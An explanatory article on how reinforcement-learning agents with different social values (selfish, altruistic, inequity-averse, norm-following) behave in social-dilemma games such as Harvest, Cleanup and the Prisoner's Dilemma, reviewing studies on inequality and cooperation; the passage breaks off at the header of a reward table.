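# What happens when learning agents with different values interact: inequality, defection cascades and unexpected cooperation

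## What does it mean for learning agents to have different values?

Multi-agent reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which several agents learn by trial and error in a shared environment. After each action, an agent receives a number, its reward, and over time it learns to choose the actions that bring more. The designer decides what earns reward. If the designer rewards one agent for the apples it picks itself and another for the apples everybody picks, the two will learn to behave differently in the same orchard. In this field, an agent's value is whatever its total reward makes it pursue, such as its own payoff, the group's payoff, equal shares or obedience to a norm, and having a value in this sense doesn't require feelings or convictions.

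A group of learning agents is a mixed population (heterogeneous, in the technical literature) if its members have different values, and a uniform population if they all have the same values. It is often hard to predict how either kind of group will behave from the design of its agents. McKee, Gemp and colleagues (2020), in *Social Diversity and Social Preferences in Mixed-Motive Reinforcement Learning*, trained groups entirely of altruists and found that a few agents ended up with most of the reward. Hughes, Leibo and colleagues (2018), in *Inequity aversion improves cooperation in intertemporal social dilemmas*, found that a single envious agent among five could keep a shared resource from collapsing. In some simple games, however, each agent's behaviour follows directly from its value. These games are a good starting point because we can see exactly what has to change before predictions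 based on the agents' values fail.

### One learner, then several

The simplest learner keeps a table. For every situation it can be in (a state, $s$) and every action $a$ open to it, the table holds an estimate $Q(s,a)$ of the reward that will follow, now and later. After each step the agent corrects one entry:

$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow Q(s,a) + \eta\,\big[\,r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a') - Q(s,a)\,\big]$$

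Here $r$ is the reward the agent has just received, $s'$ the new state, $\gamma$ a discount factor that makes later reward count for less, and $\eta$ the learning rate, which sets how far one experience moves the estimate. Tennant, Hailes and Musolesi (2023), in *Modeling Moral Choices in Social Dilemmas with Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, used this rule with $\eta = 0.01$ for pairs of agents playing 10,000 rounds of a game in which each either cooperates or defects. If every entry is still zero and an agent earns 4 by defecting, the entry for defection rises to 0.04, so it takes many more such rounds before the table reflects the game's rewards. The agents began by acting at random and relied more and more on their tables. An agent's policy is the rule by which it picks an action from what it observes. When the agent observes a picture of a small world instead of just the last pair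 of moves, a neural network replaces the table, but actions that brought more reward than expected still become more likely.

The theory behind this rule has one learner in it. As Littman (1994), in *Markov Games as a Framework for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, pointed out, any other agent can then only be part of the scenery, with fixed behaviour. His remedy was the Markov game. It has a set of states. In each state all $N$ agents act at once, and their joint action $\vec a = (a_1, \dots, a_N)$ together with the state determines the probabilities of the next state. Each agent $i$ receives its own reward $r_i(s, \vec a)$, usually sees only part of the state, and learns a policy that maximises its expected discounted sum of rewards:

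$$V_i = \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t\, r_i(s_t, \vec a_t)\Big]$$

Every agent's reward depends on the vector $\vec a$. Even when an agent's total reward consists only of its own payoff, the other agents partly determine that payoff and the state it will face next.

Littman's own paper treated two agents with opposed goals. Research on mixed values mostly concerns social dilemmas, in which each agent gains by defecting but all do better if all cooperate. Hughes and colleagues give a slightly looser definition that suits large groups. Each agent must get a higher reward when everyone cooperates than when everyone defects or when it alone cooperates. Defecting must also bring a higher reward than cooperating when few others cooperate (*fear*), when most others do (*greed*), or both. Researchers check whether a game meets these conditions by drawing a Schelling diagram, which plots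 the rewards for one more cooperator and one more defector against the number of cooperators already in the group.

### Harvest and Cleanup

Most experiments use one of two small gridworlds. In one of them, Harvest, agents pick apples, each worth a reward of 1, and apples grow back only near other apples. In the version by Hughes and colleagues, the chance that an apple regrows on an empty spot at each time step depends on how many apples are within two steps: zero with none, 0.5 per cent with one, 2 per cent with two, and 5 per cent with three or more. The average wait is therefore 200 steps beside a lone apple and 20 in a dense patch, in an episode of 1,000 steps. An agent that takes the last apple in a patch gets its reward at once, but no apples grow there again for anyone until the episode ends. *A multi-agent reinforcement learning model of common-pool resource appropriation* (Perolat,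 Beattie and colleagues, 2017) introduced the game as a model of fisheries, pastures and groundwater.

Unlike Harvest, which requires agents to show restraint, Cleanup requires them to work. Apples grow in a field, but more slowly as waste builds up in a river elsewhere on the map. Nothing grows once waste covers 40 per cent of the river, and each episode starts just beyond that point, so no agent gets any reward unless someone cleans. An agent has to leave the field to clean, and the apples that grow as a result go to whoever is in the field.

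In both games, agents can also fire a beam at each other. In the version by Hughes and colleagues, a hit subtracts 50 from the target's reward and 1 from the shooter's. In Perolat and colleagues' original Harvest, the beam removes the target for 25 steps without changing anyone's reward. Researchers still build on both games. For example, *OpenSocialJax* (2026) remakes them with hidden rules that the agents have to work out as they play. Maps, group sizes and growth rates vary widely between studies, so apple counts from different papers are not comparable.

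It is also not obvious what "cooperate" means when agents can only move, turn and fire. Researchers usually train some policies under conditions that favour cooperation and others under conditions that favour defection, then mix them and compare their payoffs in a Schelling diagram. Whether cooperating is the better choice depends on the policies this training produces. *SocialJax* (Guo, Shi and colleagues, 2025) found that in its open Harvest map, an agent does better by cooperating as long as all its co-players cooperate. *Quantifying the Self-Interest Level of Markov Social Dilemmas* (Willis, Du and colleagues, 2025) found that in its version of Harvest, an agent always does better by defecting, however many of the others defect. The two papers used different maps and different trained cooperators, and a Schelling diagram reflects those cooperators as much as the game.

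Designers can also be wrong about whether their own game is a social dilemma. Willis and colleagues tested a third gridworld, Externality Mushrooms, in which red mushrooms reward only the eater and green ones reward everyone. It failed their test for a social dilemma, despite looking like one, because even a selfish agent does best by eating green mushrooms. Eating one makes more green mushrooms grow, and the agent is rewarded again when its co-players eat those later.

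### Values as transformed rewards

Each agent receives a game reward from the environment, such as apples or points in a matrix game. Designers give an agent different values by changing this reward before the agent learns from it. The part they add or substitute is called the intrinsic reward. McKee and colleagues take this idea from interdependence theory in social psychology, which distinguishes a game's "given matrix", the payoffs set by the rules, from its "effective matrix", the same outcomes as a particular player values them. Designers commonly change the reward in one of three ways.

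Social value orientation (SVO) states as an angle how an agent weighs its own reward against the rewards of others. In the form used by Madhushani, Leibo and colleagues (2023), in *Heterogeneous Social Value Orientation Leads to Meaningful Diversity in Sequential Social Dilemmas*, the agent learns from a weighted sum:

$$\hat r_i = r_i \cos\theta_i + \bar r_{-i} \sin\theta_i$$

where $\bar r_{-i}$ is the mean reward of all the other agents. At 0° the agent is selfish. At 90° it is a pure altruist, for which its own apples count for nothing. (McKee and colleagues use a different version, which penalises an agent for missing a target split.) Because the formula takes the mean of the others, 45° is less generous than it sounds. In a group of five, an agent at 45° gives as much weight to itself as to the other four together. Equal weight on every member requires $\tan\theta = 4$, an angle of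 about 76°.

Inequity aversion is older and comes from economics. Fehr and Schmidt (1999), in *A Theory of Fairness, Competition and Cooperation*, proposed it to explain why people in laboratory games give money away and pay to punish. An inequity-averse agent gets

$$U_i = r_i - \frac{1}{N-1}\Big[\,\alpha_i \sum_{j:\;r_j > r_i} (r_j - r_i) \;+\; \beta_i \sum_{j:\;r_j < r_i} (r_i - r_j)\Big]$$

The $\alpha$ term, which researchers call envy, subtracts reward when others have more. The $\beta$ term, called guilt, subtracts reward when others have less. Fehr and Schmidt argue that $\alpha$ exceeds $\beta$ in most people. The formula compares payoffs that arrive at the same time, which works in a matrix game but not in a gridworld, where one agent may pick an apple thirty steps after another. Hughes and colleagues therefore replaced $r$ in the two comparison terms with a running total that fades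 over time. As a result, a guilty agent that gets ahead once loses reward for many steps afterward.

A norm can do without payoffs altogether. Tennant and colleagues built an agent that follows the rule "do not defect against someone who has just cooperated":

$$R_i^t = \begin{cases} -\xi & \text{if } a_i^t = D \text{ and } a_j^{t-1} = C \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

They set $\xi = 5$, slightly above or equal to the largest payoff in any of their games. The formula does not include the points that the agent and its partner win. If the partner has just defected, this agent gets zero whether it cooperates or defects.

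### A game in which values settle everything

Suppose an agent with SVO angle $\theta$ plays the Prisoner's Dilemma once. Each player gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 4 and the cooperator gets 0.

If the other player cooperates, cooperating is worth $3\cos\theta + 3\sin\theta$ and defecting is worth $4\cos\theta$, so cooperating is better when $3\sin\theta > \cos\theta$, or $\tan\theta > 1/3$. If the other player defects, cooperating is worth $4\sin\theta$ and defecting is worth $\cos\theta + \sin\theta$, which gives the same condition. The threshold is about 18.4°.

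| SVO angle | Other cooperates: cooperate / defect | Other defects: cooperate / defect | Better action |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0° | 3.00 / 4.00 | 0.00 / 1.00 | Defect |
| 10° | 3.48 / 3.94 | 0.69 / 1.16 | Defect |
| 30° | 4.10 / 3.46 | 2.00 / 1.37 | Cooperate |
| 90° | 3.00 / 0.00 | 4.00 / 1.00 | Cooperate |

The two conditions coincide because cooperating in this game lowers the agent's own payoff by 1 and raises the other player's by 3, whatever the other player does. An SVO agent's best one-shot action therefore depends only on its own value. In a randomly paired population of SVO agents, of any size and mix of values, the number that cooperate once they have learned the game is the number with values above 18.4°.

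### What breaks the link

A small change in payoffs can lead two agents with identical values to unequal outcomes. Madhushani and colleagues use a Prisoner's Dilemma in which the lone defector gets 5 instead of 4. Cooperating with a cooperator now lowers an agent's own payoff by 2 and raises the other's by 3, so it requires $\tan\theta > 2/3$, or an angle above 33.7°. Cooperating with a defector lowers the agent's payoff by 1 and raises the other's by 4, so an angle above 14.0° is enough. An agent at 20° should therefore defect on cooperators and cooperate with defectors. When two such agents meet, the stable outcomes are those in which one cooperates and the other exploits it, and their values don't determine which agent does which.

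Their Stag Hunt is even harder to resolve with altruism. Two hunters who cooperate get 4 each, a defector gets a safe 2, and a lone cooperator gets 0. An agent that cooperates with a defector gets 2 less than it would by defecting, and the defector gains nothing, so this is a mistake at any angle below 90°. Cooperating with a cooperator is always right. A more altruistic agent therefore still has to know what its partner will do.

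Changing the kind of value has a similar effect, even in the game where SVO determined everything. An inequity-averse agent that exploits a cooperator there gets $4 - 4\beta$, against 3 for cooperating, so it cooperates once $\beta$ exceeds 1/4. Against a defector, it gets $-4\alpha$ for cooperating and 1 for defecting, so it defects. It is therefore a conditional cooperator, an agent that cooperates only as long as enough others do. Fehr and Schmidt reached a general conclusion about people in *A Theory of Fairness, Competition, and Cooperation*, whose abstract says that the economic environment determines whether fair or selfish types dominate the equilibrium, the state in which nobody gains by changing strategy alone.

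Resources that persist over time further weaken the link between agents' values and their behavior, because an action now changes everyone's payoffs later. Willis and colleagues trained purely selfish agents in Harvest, adding players one at a time. Groups of two to four kept the apples growing in all five training runs, while groups of five to seven stripped the map. The agents' values were the same throughout, but each harvester bore a smaller share of the future damage as the group grew.

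The angle that suffices for cooperation in a matrix game doesn't predict the angle needed in a gridworld either. Guo and colleagues trained agents at 22.5°, above the worked example's threshold of 18.4°, though they used the target-split version of SVO. In Cleanup these agents earned a return of 0.06, compared with about 51 at 45° and 1,060 at 67.5°. Willis and colleagues let each agent keep a share $s$ of its reward and divided the rest equally among the others. They found that selfish groups became cooperative once $s$ fell to about 0.29 in Harvest and 0.25 in Cleanup. Keeping a share $s$ is the same, up to scale, as a weighted-sum SVO with $\tan\theta = (1-s)/s$, so these shares correspond to angles of about 68° and 72°. The figures depend on maps and training, and five runs per setting is not many, but the threshold was far above 18.4° in both studies.

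Partner selection, a rule that lets agents choose whom they play with, can make cooperation the better strategy for an agent with no regard for others. In the earlier Prisoner's Dilemma example, if cooperators abandon anyone who defects on them, a defector soon finds only other defectors to play with. It earns 4 once and 1 per round from then on, while a cooperator among cooperators earns 3 per round and leads by 6 to 5 after two rounds.

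A selfish agent may behave well or badly depending on whether some other agent has a value that makes punishing worthwhile. In Hughes and colleagues' games, the fine is 50, so an apple worth 1 isn't worth taking once the chance of being fined for it exceeds 2 per cent. But other agents may not punish, because the shooter loses 1 with each hit and gains no apples.

Finally, all the agents are learning at once, so the best policy for each one changes as it learns. In Perolat and colleagues' Harvest game, the agents at first collected plenty of apples by wandering at random. As each got better at harvesting, the group's total fell, at its lowest to less than half of what they had collected by moving randomly. Earlier training also affects the outcome. Willis and colleagues found that agents starting from policies learned alone could reach cooperation while keeping a somewhat larger share of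 their own reward than agents that had already settled into selfish policies together.

### How to tell how well a group has done

With one agent there is one score. With several, the choice of score can decide whether an experiment looks like a success.

The *cooperation rate* is either the fraction of agents that cooperate at a given time, as *Exploring cooperation mechanisms via deep reinforcement learning in network common-pool resource games* (2026) defines it, or the fraction of actions that are cooperative. Gridworlds don't label actions as cooperative, so researchers use a proxy. Guo and colleagues count cleaned river tiles in Cleanup and unpicked apples in Harvest. They note that the Harvest count can mislead, because agents so altruistic that they leave every apple for others score very well on it.

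*Collective return* is the sum of all agents' game rewards over an episode. It rightly excludes intrinsic reward, because only game reward shows who got the apples. In one of Willis and colleagues' Cleanup groups, an agent became a full-time cleaner and picked no apples. Its game reward was zero, but its total reward was good because it received a share of every apple the others picked as intrinsic reward.

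The *equality score* is one minus the Gini coefficient, the economists' standard index of inequality. With $R_i$ for the return of agent $i$ over the episode,

$$E = 1 - \frac{\sum_{i}\sum_{j}|R_i - R_j|}{2N\sum_i R_i}$$

Equal shares give a score of 1. With non-negative returns, the lowest possible score under this formula is $1/N$, so a group of five in which one agent takes everything scores 0.2. Papers usually describe 0 as one agent having everything, which is only approximately true. Heavy fining can push returns below zero, which makes the score meaningless.

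*Median return*, the return of the middle agent, and *minimum return*, that of the worst-off one, complete the set. Consider three invented groups of five:

| Group | Individual returns | Collective return | Equality score | Median | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20, 20, 20, 20, 20 | 100 | 1.00 | 20 | 20 |
| B | 130, 10, 5, 5, 0 | 150 | 0.29 | 5 | 0 |
| C | 40, 40, 40, 0, 0 | 120 | 0.60 | 40 | 0 |

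B has by far the highest collective return, 50% more than A's, although four of its five members are worse off than anyone in A. McKee and colleagues turned to the median because they found that collective return didn't reflect how unequal some of their groups were. The median can also be misleading, since C's is twice A's even though two of its agents get nothing. Measuring only equality has a similar problem, because five agents with one apple each score a perfect 1.

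It also matters when the measurement is made. Tennant and colleagues compute equality and the minimum payoff in each round, then add up the results. If two agents take turns exploiting each other, earning 4 and 1 in one round and 1 and 4 in the next, the two-player formula gives an equality of 0.4 in each round, although the agents' totals of 5 and 5 are perfectly equal.

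## Why can a population of altruists produce inequality?

In one game, two players each choose to take or yield. If one takes and the other yields, the taker gets 3 and the yielder gets 1. If both make the same choice, neither gets anything.

Two selfish players both want to take, while two pure altruists, who each count only the other's payoff, both want to yield. Suppose each player chooses at random, with odds that leave its partner indifferent between the two actions (the symmetric mixed equilibrium). Selfish players then take with probability 3/4. Against such a partner, taking wins 3 a quarter of the time and yielding wins 1 three quarters of the time, so both are worth 0.75. Altruists take with probability 1/4. In either pair, the players choose different actions only 3/8 of the time, so the pair earns 3/8 × 4 = 1.5 on average. A selfish player and an altruist together earn 4, because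 both prefer the outcome in which the selfish player takes, but the selfish player gets 3 and the altruist gets 1.

Players that learn rarely stay at these odds, because any deviation tends to grow. If one altruist starts taking slightly more than a quarter of the time, yielding becomes better for its partner, which learns to yield more. Taking then becomes better for the first altruist, since its partner would get nothing if both yielded. The difference grows until one always takes and the other always yields. Together they now earn 4 instead of 1.5, but the one that takes gets three times as much as the other. It has no altruistic reason to stop, because if it yielded too, its partner's payoff would fall from 1 to 0. Two selfish players drift into the same roles. Since the players in each pair have identical values, small accidents early in training decide who gets which role.

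McKee and colleagues quote the psychologists Harold Kelley and John Thibaut, who described the underlying problem in 1978. They wrote that in a number of two-player games, if one person acts to benefit the other, the second person does better by following their own payoffs than by returning the favour.

### Thirty agents, five at a time

McKee and colleagues studied whether groups handle social dilemmas better when their members have different values. They trained populations of 30 agents, each with its own policy, and drew five at a time to play episodes of 1,000 steps. The games were Cleanup and HarvestPatch. HarvestPatch is a variant of Harvest in which apples grow in separate patches, so agents can destroy one patch while the others survive.

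For each game, they trained 12 uniform populations, four each at SVO angles of 0°, 45° and 90°. They also trained 80 mixed populations, for which they drew 30 angles from a normal distribution. They trained four of these for each combination of five means, from 15° to 75°, and four standard deviations, from 5.6° to 11.3°.

Their agents maximised

$$U_i = r_i - w\,\big|\theta_i^{\text{SVO}} - \theta_i\big|, \qquad \theta_i = \arctan\!\left(\frac{\bar r_{-i}}{r_i}\right)$$

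where $r_i$ and $\bar r_{-i}$ are again the agent's own reward and the others' mean, and $w$ is a weight. The reward angle $\theta_i$ describes how reward is currently split between the agent and the others, and the agent loses reward in proportion to its distance from the target angle $\theta_i^{\text{SVO}}$. The angle uses running totals that fade over time, as inequity aversion does in gridworlds.

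This formula rewards a ratio, so an agent with a target of 90° that gets nothing is exactly on target whether the others average 0.1 or 100. Under the weighted sum that Madhushani and colleagues use, a 90° agent would value the second outcome a thousand times as highly as the first. The target-angle altruist also keeps its own game reward in full, so picking an apple still earns it 1 before the penalty.

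A whole group also can't reach a target ratio above 45°. At 45°, each agent aims to get as much as the average of the others, and all of them can do so at once. Above 45°, each aims to get less than the others' average, but at least one agent always gets as much as that average or more. So in a uniform population of altruists, at least one agent is off target whenever anyone picks an apple.

The shape of the penalty also pushes agents to extremes. Suppose the other agents' rewards average 1. An altruist that gets nothing is on target, one that gets 1 is 45° off, one that gets 2 is 63° off, and one that gets 3 is 72° off. The first unit of reward increases the penalty far more than the third, although each adds the same amount of game reward. In this simplified calculation, an agent does better by taking either nothing or a lot than by taking a little. McKee and colleagues don't make this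 argument, but it fits their report that uniform altruists got their reward mostly from apples or mostly from meeting the target, and seldom from both.

Demir, Aydın and colleagues (2026) point out in *Fairness over Equality* that the ratio is harder to interpret when rewards are negative. The angle is −45° both when an agent gains 1 while the others lose 1, which looks selfish, and when it loses 1 while they gain 1, which looks altruistic. McKee and colleagues' agents had negative returns early in training because they fined each other so often.

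### What the altruists earned

| Population | HarvestPatch: collective return | HarvestPatch: equality | Cleanup: collective return | Cleanup: equality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform, 0° | 587.6 | 0.90 | −9.9 | 0.16 |
| Uniform, 45° | 665.9 | 0.97 | 1.1 | 0.54 |
| Uniform, 90° | 1552.7 | 0.29 | 563.8 | 0.41 |
| Mixed, mean 15° | 553.4 | 0.90 | −0.1 | 0.34 |
| Mixed, mean 30° | 658.7 | 0.94 | 2.0 | 0.40 |
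| Mixed, mean 45° | 764.1 | 0.95 | 6.3 | 0.38 |
| Mixed, mean 60° | 860.9 | 0.91 | 318.5 | 0.64 |
| Mixed, mean 75° | 1167.9 | 0.76 | 1938.5 | 0.87 |

In HarvestPatch, the uniform altruists had the highest collective return, more than twice that of the uniform 45° populations. But their equality score was 0.29, against 0.97 at 45°. A population of 30 would get about that score if nine agents shared everything equally and the rest got nothing. The high total and the low equality probably both arise because most agents leave the apples alone, and the few that pick them seldom empty a patch.

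In Cleanup, the mixed populations with a mean of 75° earned over three times the collective return of the uniform altruists, and their equality score was 0.87, compared with 0.41 for the altruists. Most of the other equality scores for Cleanup mean little, because those populations earned almost nothing.

McKee and colleagues also compared median returns. In HarvestPatch, the median return averaged 27.8 across mixed populations and 15.8 across uniform ones (Welch's t-test, t = 4.21, p < 0.001). In Cleanup, the averages were 14.4 and 4.2 (t = 2.43, p = 0.020).

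The figure of 15.8 is an average over selfish, 45° and altruistic populations, but the altruists' median can be roughly estimated from it. The medians are consistent with the collective returns only if the collective returns are sums over all 30 agents. In that case, the mean return in HarvestPatch was about 20 for a selfish agent, 22 for a 45° agent and 52 for an altruist. The selfish and 45° populations shared almost equally, so their medians were probably close to their means. For the average to be 15.8, the altruists' median must have been about 6. The typical altruist would then have got about a ninth of the altruists' mean return, and less than a third of what a selfish agent got in a selfish population.

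Fixed roles also cause trouble when the groups keep changing. If nine of the 30 altruists picked apples and the rest never did, one in seven randomly drawn groups of five would contain no picker, and those groups' apples would go to waste.

### How a few agents come to collect what the rest give up

McKee and colleagues call this a variant of the lazy agent problem. *Value-Decomposition Networks For Cooperative Multi-Agent Learning* (Sunehag, Lever and colleagues, 2017) introduced the term for a failure that occurs when several agents learn from a single joint reward. *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2018) explains that once one agent has learned to do something useful, anything a second agent tries may get in the first agent's way and lower the joint reward, so the second agent learns to do nothing. *A Review of Cooperation in Multi-agent Learning* (2023) traces the problem to credit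 assignment, because an agent can't tell how much of the joint reward its own actions produced.

In Cleanup, inequality among altruists could arise as follows. Suppose all agents share the reward for every apple picked. One agent happens to start near the orchard and picks ten apples while another wanders beside the river. Both receive the same reward, so both become more likely to repeat what they were doing. Later the agent at the river tries the orchard. It mostly picks apples the first agent would have picked anyway, so the shared reward hardly rises, then falls when waste builds up in the river. The agent learns to stay at the river. A pure altruist has even less reason to go to the orchard, because every apple it picks is one that somebody else can't have.

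Calling this agent "lazy" is misleading, since it may be doing all the cleaning. The name fits better in HarvestPatch, where an agent only has to leave apples alone.

McKee and colleagues inferred these roles from the returns. They examined agents' behavior in one mixed population per game, with a mean SVO of 75° and a standard deviation of 7.5°, over 100 episodes. In those populations, values did help to determine roles, as they did for the selfish player and the altruist in the take-or-yield game. In Cleanup, agents with higher SVO angles cleaned more of the river and left to clean it while apples were still in view. In HarvestPatch, they more often spared the last apple in a patch and kept further away from other agents. Small differences in values also led to larger differences in outcomes. Each extra degree of SVO went with about 1.5 extra degrees of reward angle in HarvestPatch and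 2.1 in Cleanup.

More direct evidence on roles in uniform groups comes from Wei, Ogura and colleagues (2022), in *Integrated Altruistic and Fairness Preference Induces Advanced Mutual Cooperation*. They trained pairs of agents in a version of Cleanup in which the cleaning beam failed half the time, and counted an agent as a cleaner if it used the beam at least 50 times per episode. When both agents learned from the pair's average reward, one became a cleaner and the other a free rider in all ten runs. The equality score was 0.06, where 0 means one agent gets everything.

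Selfish pairs also split into a cleaner and a free rider in all ten runs, so altruism isn't necessary for the roles to form. But the selfish pairs' equality score was 0.34, and altruism seems to make the roles more unequal. This is probably because a selfish agent keeps cleaning only if it gets some apples, while an agent rewarded for its partner's apples can keep cleaning without getting any.

Wei and colleagues also varied how much weight each agent gave to the other's reward. As this weight rose, the agents cleaned more and divided the cleaning more evenly. But at the most altruistic setting, the cleaning became one-sided again and equality fell sharply.

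*Altruism and Fair Objective in Mixed-Motive Markov games* (Xu, Braud and colleagues, 2026) found a similar division in a larger group of seven Cleanup agents, each trained to maximise the group's total. Only two learned to pick apples, while the other five cleaned or did nothing. The Gini coefficient was close to 0.8, an equality score of about 0.2. The researchers kept episodes to 100 steps to give agents starting near the orchard an advantage. Their plots show how results fluctuated during training but not how they differed between independent runs, so it isn't clear how often the group would end up this way.

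A little self-interest can lead to a better division of labour. In *The Importance of Credo in Multiagent Learning*, Radke, Larson and Brecht (2022) let agents learn from a mixture of their own reward, their team's average and the whole group's average. Two mixtures produced high equality and clearly higher rewards than those of agents that shared everything. A follow-up, *Learning to Learn Group Alignment* (2023), reports that agents in Cleanup that learned only from the whole group's average settled into three pickers and three cleaners, which wasn't the best arrangement. Agents that gave 20 per cent of the weight to their own reward found a better one, because their own apples gave them a stronger signal to learn from.

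These experiments support the proposed mechanism, but they don't replicate McKee and colleagues' result. The agents in these experiments valued a total or average that included their own reward, whereas a 90° agent with a target angle reaches its target only when its own reward is zero.

### Is it diversity or a lower angle?

McKee and colleagues conclude that diverse values let a population avoid the extreme roles found among uniform altruists. Their experiment can't establish this, because they didn't train a uniform population at 75°. Their most striking comparison is between mixed populations with a mean of 75° and uniform ones at 90°, which differ in both the average and the spread of their values.

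The average angle could matter a great deal even without diversity. A 90° agent is on target when it gets nothing, but a 75° agent aims for about 27 per cent of what the others get on average, so getting nothing leaves it 15° off target. Thirty agents at exactly 75° would therefore all have some reason to pick apples, and they might have shared more evenly than the altruists.

Mixed and uniform populations can be compared at the same average angle only at 45°, where the differences are small. In HarvestPatch, the mixed populations collected 764.1 and the uniform ones 665.9, but the mixed populations' returns had a standard deviation of 236.3. The mixed populations were also slightly less equal (0.95 against 0.97). In Cleanup, neither kind collected more than a few apples. This isn't conclusive evidence against diversity, because at 45° all agents can be on target at once, which leaves less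 conflict over roles for diversity to resolve.

Among the mixed populations in HarvestPatch, a wider spread of values went with a slightly higher median return when the average angle was high (p = 0.030 for the interaction). McKee and colleagues found no significant effect of this kind in Cleanup (p = 0.30), where the mixed populations had looked much better. Even when values were diverse, more altruism went with more inequality. In HarvestPatch, the mixed populations' equality fell from 0.95 to 0.91 and then 0.76 as their average angle rose from 45° to 60° and 75°.

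McKee and colleagues chose the weight $w$ by training uniform altruists in populations of 20 and keeping the value that gave the highest collective return, 0.2 in HarvestPatch and 0.1 in Cleanup. They then used these weights for every population. This choice favored the uniform altruists in collective return, so it can't explain why mixed populations beat them in Cleanup. But they didn't consider equality when choosing the weights. With a different weight, the altruists might have collected less and shared it more evenly, and the 45° populations might have learned to clean.

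The evidence that uniform altruists become unequal is therefore stronger than the evidence that diversity prevents this inequality. In HarvestPatch, the uniform altruists' equality score had a standard deviation of only 0.03, and experiments with other reward formulas and learning algorithms have since produced similar roles. Training uniform populations at 60° and 75° would show how much diversity contributes to equality.

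### Giving more weight to those who have less

If inequality arises because agents care about a total or a ratio and not about who gets what, designers can try changing what the agents maximise. Wei and colleagues combined altruism with a preference for equal returns. In their Cleanup experiment, both agents became cleaners in nine of ten runs, and the equality score rose to 0.77. When they strengthened only the preference for equality, the agents divided the work and the apples more evenly, but the amount of cleaning barely changed. The amount of work done in this game depended mainly on altruism.

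Xu and colleagues replaced the sum of the agents' returns with the sum of their logarithms, known as proportional fairness. An extra apple then counts ten times as much for an agent with a return of 1 as for an agent with a return of 10. This discourages the arrangement in which five agents support two pickers, because the objective rises more when an agent with almost nothing starts picking. All seven agents learned to pick similar numbers of apples. The group collected about 120 per episode, compared with about 40 when each agent maximised the sum of returns.

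*α-fair heterogeneous agent reinforcement learning* (2026) generalises this with a parameter, α. At α = 0, agents maximise the total return. At α = 1, they maximise the sum of the logarithms of returns, and as α grows without limit, they maximise the worst-off agent's return. In both Harvest and Cleanup, higher values of α mostly led to more equal returns. But at α = 1.5, one of the two learning algorithms became unstable in Cleanup. At that setting, an agent with ten times another's return gets about a thirtieth of the weight, so training depends heavily on whichever agent is learning worst.

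In this study, agents that maximised the plain total collected nearly as many apples as the fairer groups, whereas in Xu and colleagues' study such agents collected only a third as many. The difference may arise because the newer algorithms update the agents one after another, and each update takes the previous ones into account. When all agents learn at once, they can more easily get stuck in poor roles. Better coordination seems to recover most of the lost apples, but the agents still end up with unequal shares.

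Equality can be a poor target when agents have different opportunities. Demir and colleagues trained ten agents in a version of Harvest where five earned 0.5 per apple and five earned 1.5. They used the same target-angle formula as McKee and colleagues to make the agents seek equal rewards. As in the original Harvest, agents could fire a beam that took another agent out of play for a while. Both groups fired it equally often, but the high earners spent more time out of play, which suggests that the low earners were aiming at them. A hit brings the shooter no apples, but it lowers the average reward of the others, which moves the ratio between the shooter's reward and theirs closer to the target.

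Among inequity-averse agents, by contrast, the low earners lost so much reward for falling behind that they stopped moving, which left all the remaining apples to the high earners. Demir and colleagues then compared each agent's recent reward with its own best and worst so far, instead of with the others' absolute earnings. They also changed how strongly each agent weighed fairness and how it learned about the others' rewards. Together, these changes closed the gap in time out of play, and the low earners went back to picking apples.

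## How can agents that follow a good norm end up rewarding exploiters?

The norm-following agent described earlier loses 5 if it defects against a partner that has just cooperated. Tennant and colleagues call it deontological, after ethics that judges acts by duties instead of consequences. Two such agents reliably cooperate with each other. But when they could choose their partners, these agents learned to pick the most persistent defectors in the population and cooperated with them.

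### When partners are fixed

In their 2023 experiments, Tennant and colleagues trained agents in fixed pairs. Besides the norm-follower and a selfish agent, they built a utilitarian that maximised the pair's total, a kind agent that got a reward of 5 every time it cooperated, an equality agent that valued equal payoffs, and an agent that gave kindness and equality equal weight. They ran each combination 100 times. In their Prisoner's Dilemma, two cooperators got 3 each and two defectors got 2 each. If one agent exploited the other by defecting while its partner cooperated, the defector got 4 and the cooperator got 1.

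| Pair | Result at the end of training |
|---|---|
| Any two of the utilitarian, norm-following, kind and mixed agents | Both cooperate in every run |
| Selfish agent with any of those four | The selfish agent exploits its partner in every run |
| Selfish agent with a selfish or equality agent | Both defect in every run |
| Two equality agents | Both defect in half the runs |
| Equality agent with any of the four cooperative agents | The equality agent exploits its partner in 15–20% of runs |

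The equality agent's exploitation came from unfinished learning. In longer runs it slowly became fully cooperative.

How badly the four cooperative agents did against a selfish partner depended on the payoffs. The selfish agent exploited them in 56 to 57 per cent of runs in the Volunteer's Dilemma, where mutual defection is the worst result for both players, but in at most 43 per cent in the Stag Hunt.

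A utilitarian has a reason to cooperate with a defector in this Prisoner's Dilemma, because doing so raises the pair's total from 4 to 5. The kind agent does too, since it gets 5 for cooperating whatever its partner does. The norm-follower has no such reason, because once its partner has defected, cooperating and defecting both earn it zero. Its table starts at zero, and since it can always avoid later penalties by cooperating, the entries for both actions in this situation stay at exactly zero however long it trains. Whether it tolerates exploitation may therefore depend on how the program breaks ties.

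Tennant and colleagues warned that blindly following too narrow a norm could do harm. They also suggested letting agents choose their partners. They expected utilitarians to do well then, and thought equality agents were harder to predict.

### Sixteen agents and a choice of partner

In *Dynamics of Moral Behavior in Heterogeneous Populations of Learning Agents*, Tennant, Hailes and Musolesi (2024) trained nine populations of 16 agents. There were nine types of agent, each with different values. Each population had eight agents of one type and one of each other type, with a different type making up the eight each time. As in the earlier worked example, two agents got 3 each if both cooperated and 1 each if both defected. If only one defected, it got 4 and the other got 0.

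In each episode, every agent sees the last move of each of the other 15 and picks one of them to play against, which makes 16 games per episode. An agent can't turn down a partner that has picked it, so a popular agent plays many games and an unpopular one may play only the game it started. Before making its own move, each player sees only its partner's last move, which the partner may have made against a different agent.

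The agents used deep Q-learning, with neural networks in place of tables. Each agent had one network for picking partners and another for playing. The researchers ran each population 20 times, with 30,000 episodes, or 480,000 games, per run. They adapted the selection system from *Partner Selection for the Emergence of Cooperation in Multi-Agent Systems* (2019), in which purely selfish agents learned to cooperate.

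The table gives the reward for each type. In the last four columns, C means cooperate, D means defect, and the agent's own move comes first.

| Agent | Reward | C, C | C, D | D, C | D, D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
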